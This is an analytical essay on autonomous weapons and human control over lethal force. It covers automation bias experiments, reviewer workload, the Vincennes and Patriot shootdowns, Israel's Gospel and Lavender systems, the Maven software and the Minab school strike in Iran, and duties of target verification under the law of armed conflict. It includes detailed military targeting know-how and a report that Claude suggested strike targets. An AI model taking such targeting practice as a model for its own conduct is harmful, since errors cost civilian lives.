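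This does not mean that soldiers are better at attacking the right targets. A frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint at night may well mistake more than one car in fifty for a threat, and the colonel may find him harder to predict than the software. He can also refuse an order, which weakens the colonel's control but is sometimes the greatest benefit of having a person there.

The comparison with delegating to soldiers works against the version of the claim that says autonomous weapons cost commanders control because commanders no longer choose each target themselves. Commanders have always used force without choosing each target, and an autonomous weapon can even leave them better able to foresee the result. But it also introduces strikes in which nobody at any level of command chose the particular target, and delegating to soldiers provides no precedent for that.

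### Whether autonomy can increase control

The United States argues that giving up control of a function can increase control over force. Its 2019 paper describes an operator who sees an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile at it. Like the HARM anti-radiation missile, this missile finds the system by its radar emissions and guides itself there more accurately than the operator could have aimed it. The United States sees no reason not to rely on the automated function if testing shows that it only improves accuracy.

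In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued more generally that functions that "take control away from human operators" could carry out human intentions better and avoid accidents. Its example was a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot has less control over the aircraft for a few seconds, but is much more likely to avoid a crash, as any pilot would want.

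If this is right, control over functions and control over force can move in opposite directions, and "consequently" is wrong as a general rule. The missile does seem to be a counterexample to that rule, since an operator who steered it by hand would control more of the flight and be less sure of hitting the target. But the operator chose the air-defence system as the target before firing. The example therefore shows that automating tracking and attack can increase a person's control over force when that person has already selected the target. It does not show that the same is true of a weapon that selects its own targets.

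The aircraft example has another limit, which is that the system works because its engineers knew in advance what the pilot would want. Hardly any pilot wants to fly into the ground in any circumstances, so the system can serve that intention without the pilot's input. Similarly, nobody on a ship wants an incoming missile to hit it, so defensive guns best support the American argument. The commander who wants launchers destroyed has a more conditional intention. She does not want to destroy one that her own side has captured, or one with a family sheltering under it, or any of them if a ceasefire has just begun. She could write down some of these conditions before launch, but probably not all, and autonomy can serve an intention only as far as somebody has specified it beforehand.

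For targets that nobody knows of at activation, the United States argues that autonomously targeting enemy forces as they enter an area could be more discriminating than using cruder weapons, such as a marked minefield or artillery fire. The invented figures support this. If shells hit vehicles at random among 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, about 1 per cent of the vehicles they hit will be launchers. With the autonomous weapon the share rises to 32 per cent, though about two thirds of the vehicles it hits are still lorries. Whether autonomy adds to the commander's control therefore depends on what she would have used instead. It adds a good deal compared with unobserved shelling, but may well reduce her control compared with sending a pilot who has time to look at each vehicle.

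The 2019 paper also warns that a system developed and tested for striking known targets might cause unanticipated problems if a commander used it to find unknown ones. The accuracy record of homing missiles is therefore weak evidence about weapons that search for targets.

The United States also observes that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its strikes by reflex. This is correct, but it is compatible with the ICRC's inference ("consequently") that losing control of the functions means losing control of the force. Control of the functions could be necessary for control of the force without being sufficient.

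### Which function carries the inference

The ICRC named four functions, but the argument depends only on selecting and attacking. It is unclear whether losing control of acquiring and tracking would matter if a person still selected the target.

An operator who selects a target can still lose control over what the weapon hits if software does the tracking. Suppose, in another invented example, that an operator selects a launcher on a screen and software follows it. Each time another vehicle crosses its path, there is a 2 per cent chance that the track jumps to that vehicle. After 20 crossings, the chance that it has never jumped is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the operator's choice determines what the weapon hits in roughly two strikes out of three. In most of the remaining strikes, the weapon hits something that neither the operator nor the software selected.

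A person who loses control of tracking alone can therefore lose some control over force, and on a crowded road they can lose quite a lot. Better engineering can fully restore this control, because if the track never jumps to another vehicle, the operator controls which vehicle the weapon hits as fully as someone steering it by hand. But it can't restore the control lost over selection, because even if a weapon selected perfectly and struck a launcher every time, no person would have chosen which launcher it struck.

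If software only acquires objects and a person chooses among them, the person cannot choose what the software missed, but the weapon strikes only what the person chose. Whether people choose freely from what a machine shows them is a question about approval. If the machine takes over only the attack, the person still selects the target but cannot change their mind afterwards, like a gunner who has fired a shell. A machine that selects but cannot fire only proposes targets. The argument therefore needs a machine that both selects and attacks, so that no human decision comes between selection and strike. The ICRC's shorter phrase, "selecting and attacking", fits this argument better than the list of four functions.

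The word "selecting" complicates this argument. The weapon in the launcher example never compared candidates. It attacked whatever matched its target profile, so the matching determined what it hit. If selection means only a final choice between candidates, then, at least for simple weapons, the inference from control over functions to control over force depends on identification, meaning the matching of objects to a profile after activation.

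### How much "consequently" can bear

The inference is close to certain if it concerns only which object is hit and exactly when. If no person picks the vehicle, and the limits leave several that the weapon might hit, no person controls which vehicle it hits. But this is nearly true by definition, so the argument needs a further reason why the particular object matters. Such a reason is easy to find when the possible targets are people, or when two of the launchers stand beside houses, but much harder to find when the targets are ten identical missiles over an empty ocean.

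If the claim is about what kind of thing the weapon hits and what harm it does, "consequently" is too strong. How much control the user loses depends mostly on how many other things could match, how long the weapon searches, and how well the user knows the place. A captain who switches on automatic mode only over empty water loses very little control over force. The commander with 1,000 lorries in her area loses most of hers, though the same weapon might have served her well elsewhere.

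Introducing the report of its 2016 expert meeting, the ICRC wrote more cautiously that weapons that independently select and attack targets raise "the prospect of the loss of human control" over the use of force. The argument supports little more than that. A user who loses control of selection and attack loses control of force unless she has narrowed the possible targets so far that little remains to select, and knows that she has. Knowing this is harder than narrowing the targets, because her information about the area dates from before the launch.

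## When a person supervises or approves but does not control

The commander who sends an autonomous munition to attack rocket launchers loses control because the weapon picks its target after her last decision. People can still have very little influence over what a weapon hits even if they approve each strike just before it happens, or watch the weapon and can stop it if it goes wrong. These are obvious remedies because they leave target selection with a person, at least formally.

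A person who supervises or approves attacks may still lack control because they have too little time or information, trust the machine too much, have lost the skill to check it, or feel pressure to keep up with it. These problems need separate remedies. For example, adding reviewers would give each one more time, but would not help if they all read the same out-of-date file.

### How many reviewers it takes

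In an invented example, software proposes 12 targets a minute and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each. Each minute's proposals therefore take 240 seconds to review, which would occupy four people working without pause. In practice four would not be enough, because proposals arrive in bursts and reviewers who are already fully occupied cannot clear a backlog. A fifth reviewer would reduce the workload to 80 per cent of each person's time.

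In twenty seconds, a reviewer can glance at an image but cannot find out who uses a building. If one proposal in ten needs five minutes, the average review time rises to 48 seconds, and handling twelve proposals a minute requires ten reviewers. The difficult cases alone take 360 seconds of work each minute, and four reviewers have only 240 seconds between them. If the four review every proposal properly, they fall seven proposals further behind each minute. To keep up, they have to give the difficult cases the same twenty seconds as the easy ones.

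Defenders must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but a planned strike on a building usually has a deadline only because a headquarters has set one. A shortage of time to review such a strike therefore usually comes from pressure to keep pace. The headquarters could allow more time by slowing the software down or adding staff, but a commander who measures success by the number of strikes has little reason to do either.

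### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's Aegis combat system had largely correct data about the airliner.

The official inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's recordings with its crew's reports. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily along a commercial route and transmitted a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had picked up a military code, probably because his equipment was still interrogating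 the airport the airliner had left. The captain, whose ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Fogarty concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected attack might have played a major part. The large displays also didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read a series of numbers on smaller screens to see whether the aircraft was climbing. A later explanation involves the airliner's track number. The network of ships had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have received data on that aircraft instead.

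This is awkward for anyone who thinks that human control is enough and that a human decision provides it. People identified the target, selected it and fired, but they did not control what kind of aircraft they hit because they mistook it for a fighter. A rule requiring only a human decision would have allowed this strike.

The case is weaker evidence for letting the machine decide, because even with correct data the outcome would have depended on which features somebody had chosen to test. An automatic rule that checked whether the aircraft was climbing would have held fire, but one that checked whether it was approaching the ship and ignoring radio warnings would have fired on the airliner.

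### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three people.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed, and the battery had not yet received communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The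 crew's training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

To save the Tornado, the Patriot crew needed another source of information and a reason to suspect that the classification might be wrong. More time alone would not have been enough, because the same equipment would still have shown them a symbol that met every test for a missile.

On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared on another battery's screens. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The order was meant only as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Nobody had approved a strike, and the people in charge thought they still had that decision to make.

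The US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) reports 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile attacks during the main fighting of that war, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that had learned to trust the alarms would have been wrong about almost a third of them.

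### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

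People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. An introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting before further training made them more careful, although comparing different people cannot establish that. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

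Colin Holbrook and colleagues describe two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, decided which it showed, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds.

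Most people reversed their decision when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly. The robot's advice contained no information, so people would have done better to ignore it, although asking for help was reasonable because the images were deliberately hard to remember.

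In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found the same pattern with chatbots. They gave more than 1,300 people reasoning problems and secretly varied whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with working alone. Payment and feedback changed performance but did not eliminate the pattern. Reasoning puzzles differ greatly from air defence, but the result explains why an organisation may not notice the problem, because deferring to a good machine improves average performance while making the machine's errors harder to catch.

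In some conditions, people recognise objects more accurately than targeting software does. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reports that Maven, the American targeting software, recognises objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures come from army exercises that Bloomberg reported in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the software's present accuracy. If the gap still existed in some conditions, an analyst who deferred to the software would make about two and a half times as many errors as one who ignored it.

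### Losing the skill to object

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the difficult cases but takes away the practice that would prepare them.

Some of the best recent evidence that people can lose skills by relying on software comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Patients or workloads may have changed, and the study did not assign doctors at random. But if the software caused the decline, it did so within months and affected experienced doctors.

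The US Army had a version of this problem with Patriot. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the system for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the army trained crews in drills and moved people on before they could become experts. He thought that supervising an automatic system requires more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise the rare occasion when the system is wrong. It is therefore a mistake for an army to buy automation to save on training.

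Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found similar weaknesses across air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which surveyed 28 systems and examined several shootdowns, including those by Patriot and the Vincennes. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a task that is minimal yet extremely complex. To control a system, an operator needs to understand how it chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. In the incidents Bode and Watts examined, operators often lacked at least one of these.

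They argue more broadly that armed forces have set a standard for human control through practice, without anyone debating it, and that a few seconds of supervision now seems normal because states regard air defence as acceptable. This is a plausible account of how the standard fell, but it does not show that human control over such systems is always meaningless. A crew may still decide sensibly when to switch on automatic mode, and accidents reveal little about the engagements that went well.

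### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Decision-support systems do not apply force themselves. Sari stresses that this legally distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, which are subject to the rules on weapons. Definitions that join the critical functions with "and" also exclude decision-support systems, even though they can carry out most of the steps that lead to the selection of a target.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in the magazine +972. According to his *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023), a system called Habsora (the Gospel) proposed buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, had said that it used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 in a day. Intelligence officers were supposed to check the proposals before an attack.

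Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024) describes software the Israeli army used to rate people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man. Other software then reported when a marked man entered his family home, where the army often bombed him.

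If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Reviewers had too little time, but spending an hour on the same check would have caught no more of those errors, because confirming that a target is a man can't reveal that the software has marked the wrong man.

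The Israeli army replied that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules. It also said it assesses the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

The two accounts agree that people approved the targets but disagree about what the approval involved. The army's description of its procedures does not establish what officers did under pressure, and Abraham's six sources can't speak for every unit. But those sources had direct experience and described the same practice in some detail, so approval was probably nominal at least in their part of the army. Software described as a database can still determine who dies if it ranks people and analysts treat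 the ranking as final.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, puts surveillance data and strike-planning tools on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. A user can pick a target, compare available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike on the same screen. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

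When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CSIS estimates that this was ten times as many as was possible before. O'Connor reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

This pace alone does not prove that people barely looked at the targets. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 people on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes of staff time for each target. Planners had also prepared many of the targets over several years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. Rudaw cites a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer that one person had done the work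 on a thousand targets in two weeks, which at 40 hours a week would be less than five minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small". The Pentagon has not published figures that would show how long people spent reviewing each target.

It is also uncertain how much the language model inside Maven contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the exact use of the system as unclear.

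### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 175.

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack. Satellite images had shown new walls and separate entrances for almost ten years, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, citing the same investigation. An analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Some staff at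 US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. The command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the site.

In The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), the Pentagon says that Maven neither selects nor removes targets and that commanders decide on strikes. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final call, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

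This failure is due more to a lack of information than to a lack of time. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. If a hypothetical 2 per cent of database entries are out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 bad ones. Reviewers who compare the list only with the same database will approve all 20, however long they take. If they also checked recent images and caught four out of five bad targets, four would remain.

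If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff trusted the software too much, which made the lack of information worse. They believed it was checking something it was not, so they had less reason to check themselves. Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, some of which let it flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. Flagging them is sensible, but it may also encourage the same mistaken assumption unless analysts know which errors Maven still misses.

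The official findings remain incomplete. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed to verify the target adequately and acted recklessly, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. This differs from Bloomberg's account of an outdated label, though both could be true. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had not yet ordered a standard intelligence review. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

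### Whether to blame the people or the software

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians there in 2021. Her comparison shows that armed forces can make such mistakes without Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) replies, in effect, that asking whether the software made an isolated mistake is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures.

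These positions are compatible. If one target in 500 is wrong, a headquarters that strikes 100 a day makes a mistake every five days. At 1,000 a day it makes two mistakes daily, even if its staff and software are as accurate as before. Keeping the number of mistakes the same at the faster pace would require checks that cut the error rate to one in 5,000. At Minab, the command had instead reduced the staff who might have done the checking.

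It is harder to tell whether the software improves accuracy enough to compensate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of the software in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after its introduction, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up those mistakes.

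Software can also lead a person to select a target that they would not otherwise have selected. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, according to Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The ground commander selected the vehicle only because the software had acquired it, and called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

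### Which functions stayed with people

| Case | Acquiring and tracking | Selecting | Attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Machine, with people misreading the data | People | People |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Machine | Machine classified, crew approved | Crew |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Machine | Machine | Machine, once the crew had readied the launchers |
| The Gospel | Software proposed structures | People, after checks of disputed quality | People |
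| Lavender, as officers described it | Software marked people and reported when they were home | People in form, mostly software in practice | People |
| Maven in Iran | Software and existing databases, with analysts | People, from lists that software helped to compile | People |

The F/A-18 case is the only one in which a machine both selected and attacked a target. People kept those functions in the other cases, so people can lose control over the use of force without losing those functions. Neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a rule that a person must press the button would have prevented the strike on the school.

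The rate at which reviewers reject proposed targets is a better test of approval than whether a reviewer exists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers reject ten. Even if every rejection is correct, 90 wrong proposals get through. A low rejection rate can also mean the software is very good, so the test requires someone to independently investigate a sample of approved targets and see what the reviewers missed. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such figures for these wars.

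Commands may not keep records of which targets came from software. In February 2024, American strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later a senior official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, but Central Command then said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without such records, a command cannot find out whether its reviewers ever stop bad targets proposed by software.

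## What the law of armed conflict requires when a weapon selects the target

The law of armed conflict has no express rule on who must perform a weapon's critical functions. It requires the people responsible for an attack to check certain things before they use force, which is difficult if the weapon will choose its target later, when they are no longer involved.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

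Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Nobody may attack a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

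The rule of proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could foresee, so an attack that happens to kill nobody can still be unlawful.

Precautions are the practical steps that attackers must take to comply with the other two rules. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, lists them. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give warnings where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

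The most important precaution here is target verification, required by Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, that it is not civilian or specially protected, as a hospital is, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking it. States that have not joined the Protocol have the same duty under customary law.

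"Everything feasible" is a standard of effort, so a commander who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken the rule. The drafters considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military, but the United Kingdom objected that this was unrealistic. States disagree about how sure a commander must be. Sari reports that Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

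The same weapon can meet these standards in one place and fail them in another. In the earlier invented example, when a weapon searched for ten rocket launchers among 1,000 lorries, only 32 per cent of its matches were correct. That fails even the Norwegian test, which the weapon would pass only with fewer than 475 lorries. With 20 lorries, 96 per cent of its matches were correct, which might meet the French standard too. Sari thinks looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on how much harm an error would do.

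### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Suppose an informant says that a rocket launcher is hidden in a barn. The attacker first gathers information, perhaps by sending a drone to look, and then judges its reliability by asking how old the picture is and whether the informant has been right before. The third task is to classify a launcher of this kind legally as a military objective. The last, which Sari calls "individuation", is to make sure that the vehicle in the sights is the launcher and not the combine harvester parked beside it.

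Each part can fail separately. If Bloomberg's account of the Minab school strike is right, the failure was mainly in judging reliability, because staff relied on a label that was years out of date.

In NATO's targeting cycle, different people do these tasks at different times. The reviewers who validate a target work only from a folder of intelligence, sometimes weeks before the strike, and positive identification later matches the folder to a real object. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals therefore say that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which may stop being a military objective once the unit using it has moved.

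Courts have also insisted on looking at the particular target. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the tribunal's appeals judges rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

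This is awkward for anyone who launches an autonomous weapon, because they do not know which particular object it will hit.

### When an attack begins

The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack. It holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and that this decision "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, wherever it operates and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee.

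The rules on mines provide a precedent. Amended Protocol II applies several rules on attacks at the time soldiers lay a mine, which may be months before it explodes.

Other starting points for an attack are possible. According to Sari's summary, SIPRI (2021) considered activation, the moment when the weapon identifies a possible target, and the moment when it selects one for force. Diego Mauri, a legal scholar, says the attack begins when force is released. The later the starting point, the closer the legal assessment moves to a time when no person may be watching. Jonathan Kwik, another scholar Sari cites, attributes much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to different ideas of what one attack is.

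Under the ICRC's rule, the commander hunting launchers must consider every vehicle her weapon might hit, including any that could drive into the area. She might manage this with 30 vehicles, but hardly with 1,010. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and time.

### Sari's objection

Sari replies that the duty of verification concerns a specific object, and the user has no specific object to classify when activating the weapon. The user can decide in advance what counts as a hostile radar, but cannot confirm that the object the weapon will hit is one, because the weapon has not found it yet. That check remains to be done after launch, when only the weapon can do it.

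Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks, which the ICRC lets machines perform, from legal ones. A weapon that matches a signal to a stored profile is already gathering information and testing its reliability, and the law requires both. In a shorter Lieber Institute article, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own demands. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during an attack where feasible, and says that advance instructions are not enough. If the attack begins when a weapon that selects its own targets is activated, only the machine can do this work from then on.

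If only people may make legal determinations, and one of those determinations cannot be made until the weapon finds its target, then no autonomous weapon can be used lawfully. The alternative is that a machine may carry out part of the legal assessment. The ICRC accepts neither conclusion, since it wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

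No reply to Sari seems to have been published since August 2026, but one can be built from the ICRC's position. The objects in an area exist before the weapon finds them, so a person can check them in advance. If a commander has checked all ten launchers and knows that nothing else there could match the weapon's target profile, she has verified whichever one it hits, even if she doesn't know which it will be. This answers Sari when all the possible targets are known, but not when a Harpy is sent to look for radars that nobody has located.

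The ICRC also says that people must assess whether a machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. On that view, a match is evidence the user has decided in advance to rely on, much as a gunner relies on a rangefinder. She has judged that anything producing this signal, in this place and on this night, is a lawful target. Sari describes something similar, but disagrees with the ICRC about a user who can't vouch for the lawfulness of every strike her weapon might make. The ICRC would forbid her to launch it, whereas Sari would let her rely on the weapon to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, if it can do so well enough.

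### No lawful autonomous weapons, or some lawful delegation

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, hold that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They see modern war as states using executive power against individuals, so they apply the basic administrative-law principle that officials must exercise proper discretion when using such power. In their view, a weapon cannot exercise discretion, so using one to select targets breaches this duty however accurate it is. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that because the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, the human ability to hold back from a lawful attack is central to how the law restrains war.

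Both arguments identify something that a target profile leaves out, but as accounts of existing law, they depend on a premise that many states would reject. Lieblich and Benvenisti present their approach as novel, and Article 57 does not mention administrative discretion.

Bill Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, accepts delegation to software. *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby* (van Coller, 2025) reports that his 2025 book favours neither an absolute ban nor unrestricted development. Sari quotes him as calling Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human performs the precautions. Tim McFarland, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons and the law, also finds no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete the steps of targeting.

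A person can use a machine to carry out a legal duty, so Lewis's argument that international law presupposes human beings as its legal agents does not necessarily count against weapons that select their own targets. Marco Sassòli, an authority on the law of armed conflict, holds that the rules address humans, who may be far from the attack in time and place but must define its parameters and make sure that the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

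A better objection comes from Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Copeland argues that only humans can doubt in the relevant sense. Sari answers that a weapon which holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level has the same effect. That works for doubts about how well an object fits the profile, but not for doubts about something the profile omits. If children's bicycles are leaning against the launcher, the match score may stay at 98 per cent, while a person looking at the same picture would begin to wonder whether civilians are inside.

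The text of Article 57 fits the second option better, but it does not give commanders general permission to leave verification to machines. As Sari notes, "everything feasible" requires people to verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the weapon can. He makes an exception where the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection for civilians. The ICRC is stricter and says that a commander cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for omitting a precaution. She may have to use a different weapon if it would allow someone to intervene.

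### How the Harpy and the SPICE-250 divide the duty

A pilot who assigns a target to the camera-guided SPICE-250 can complete all four parts of verification before releasing the weapon. When the weapon itself searches for the target, as the radar-hunting Harpy does and as the SPICE-250 would in Sari's hypothetical case, people carry out part of the verification and the weapon carries out the rest.

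| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of radar signals; the weapon listens for transmissions | People supply examples of target types; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon tests each signal | People set the threshold; the weapon scores each image |
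| Classifying in law | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Tying the classification to an object | The weapon, using the radar signal itself | The weapon, using learned visual features, and then by tracking the object until impact |

In both cases, people decide which kinds of object are lawful targets, and the weapon identifies objects of those kinds. The SPICE-250 performs a larger share of the targeting because recognising and following a vehicle requires more than homing in on a signal. If it adjusted its own profiles or thresholds as it learned, it would also begin to determine which kinds of object are treated as lawful targets.

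The row on reliability makes the weapons' contribution look bigger than it is. A match score measures how closely a signal fits the library, but not whether the library is correct or whether the enemy has handed the radar over to a civilian airport. The American military manual's instruction that commanders review the reliability of their information covers the information behind the whole assessment. People can do this before launch, but there may be nobody doing it during the Harpy's two and a half hours in the air.

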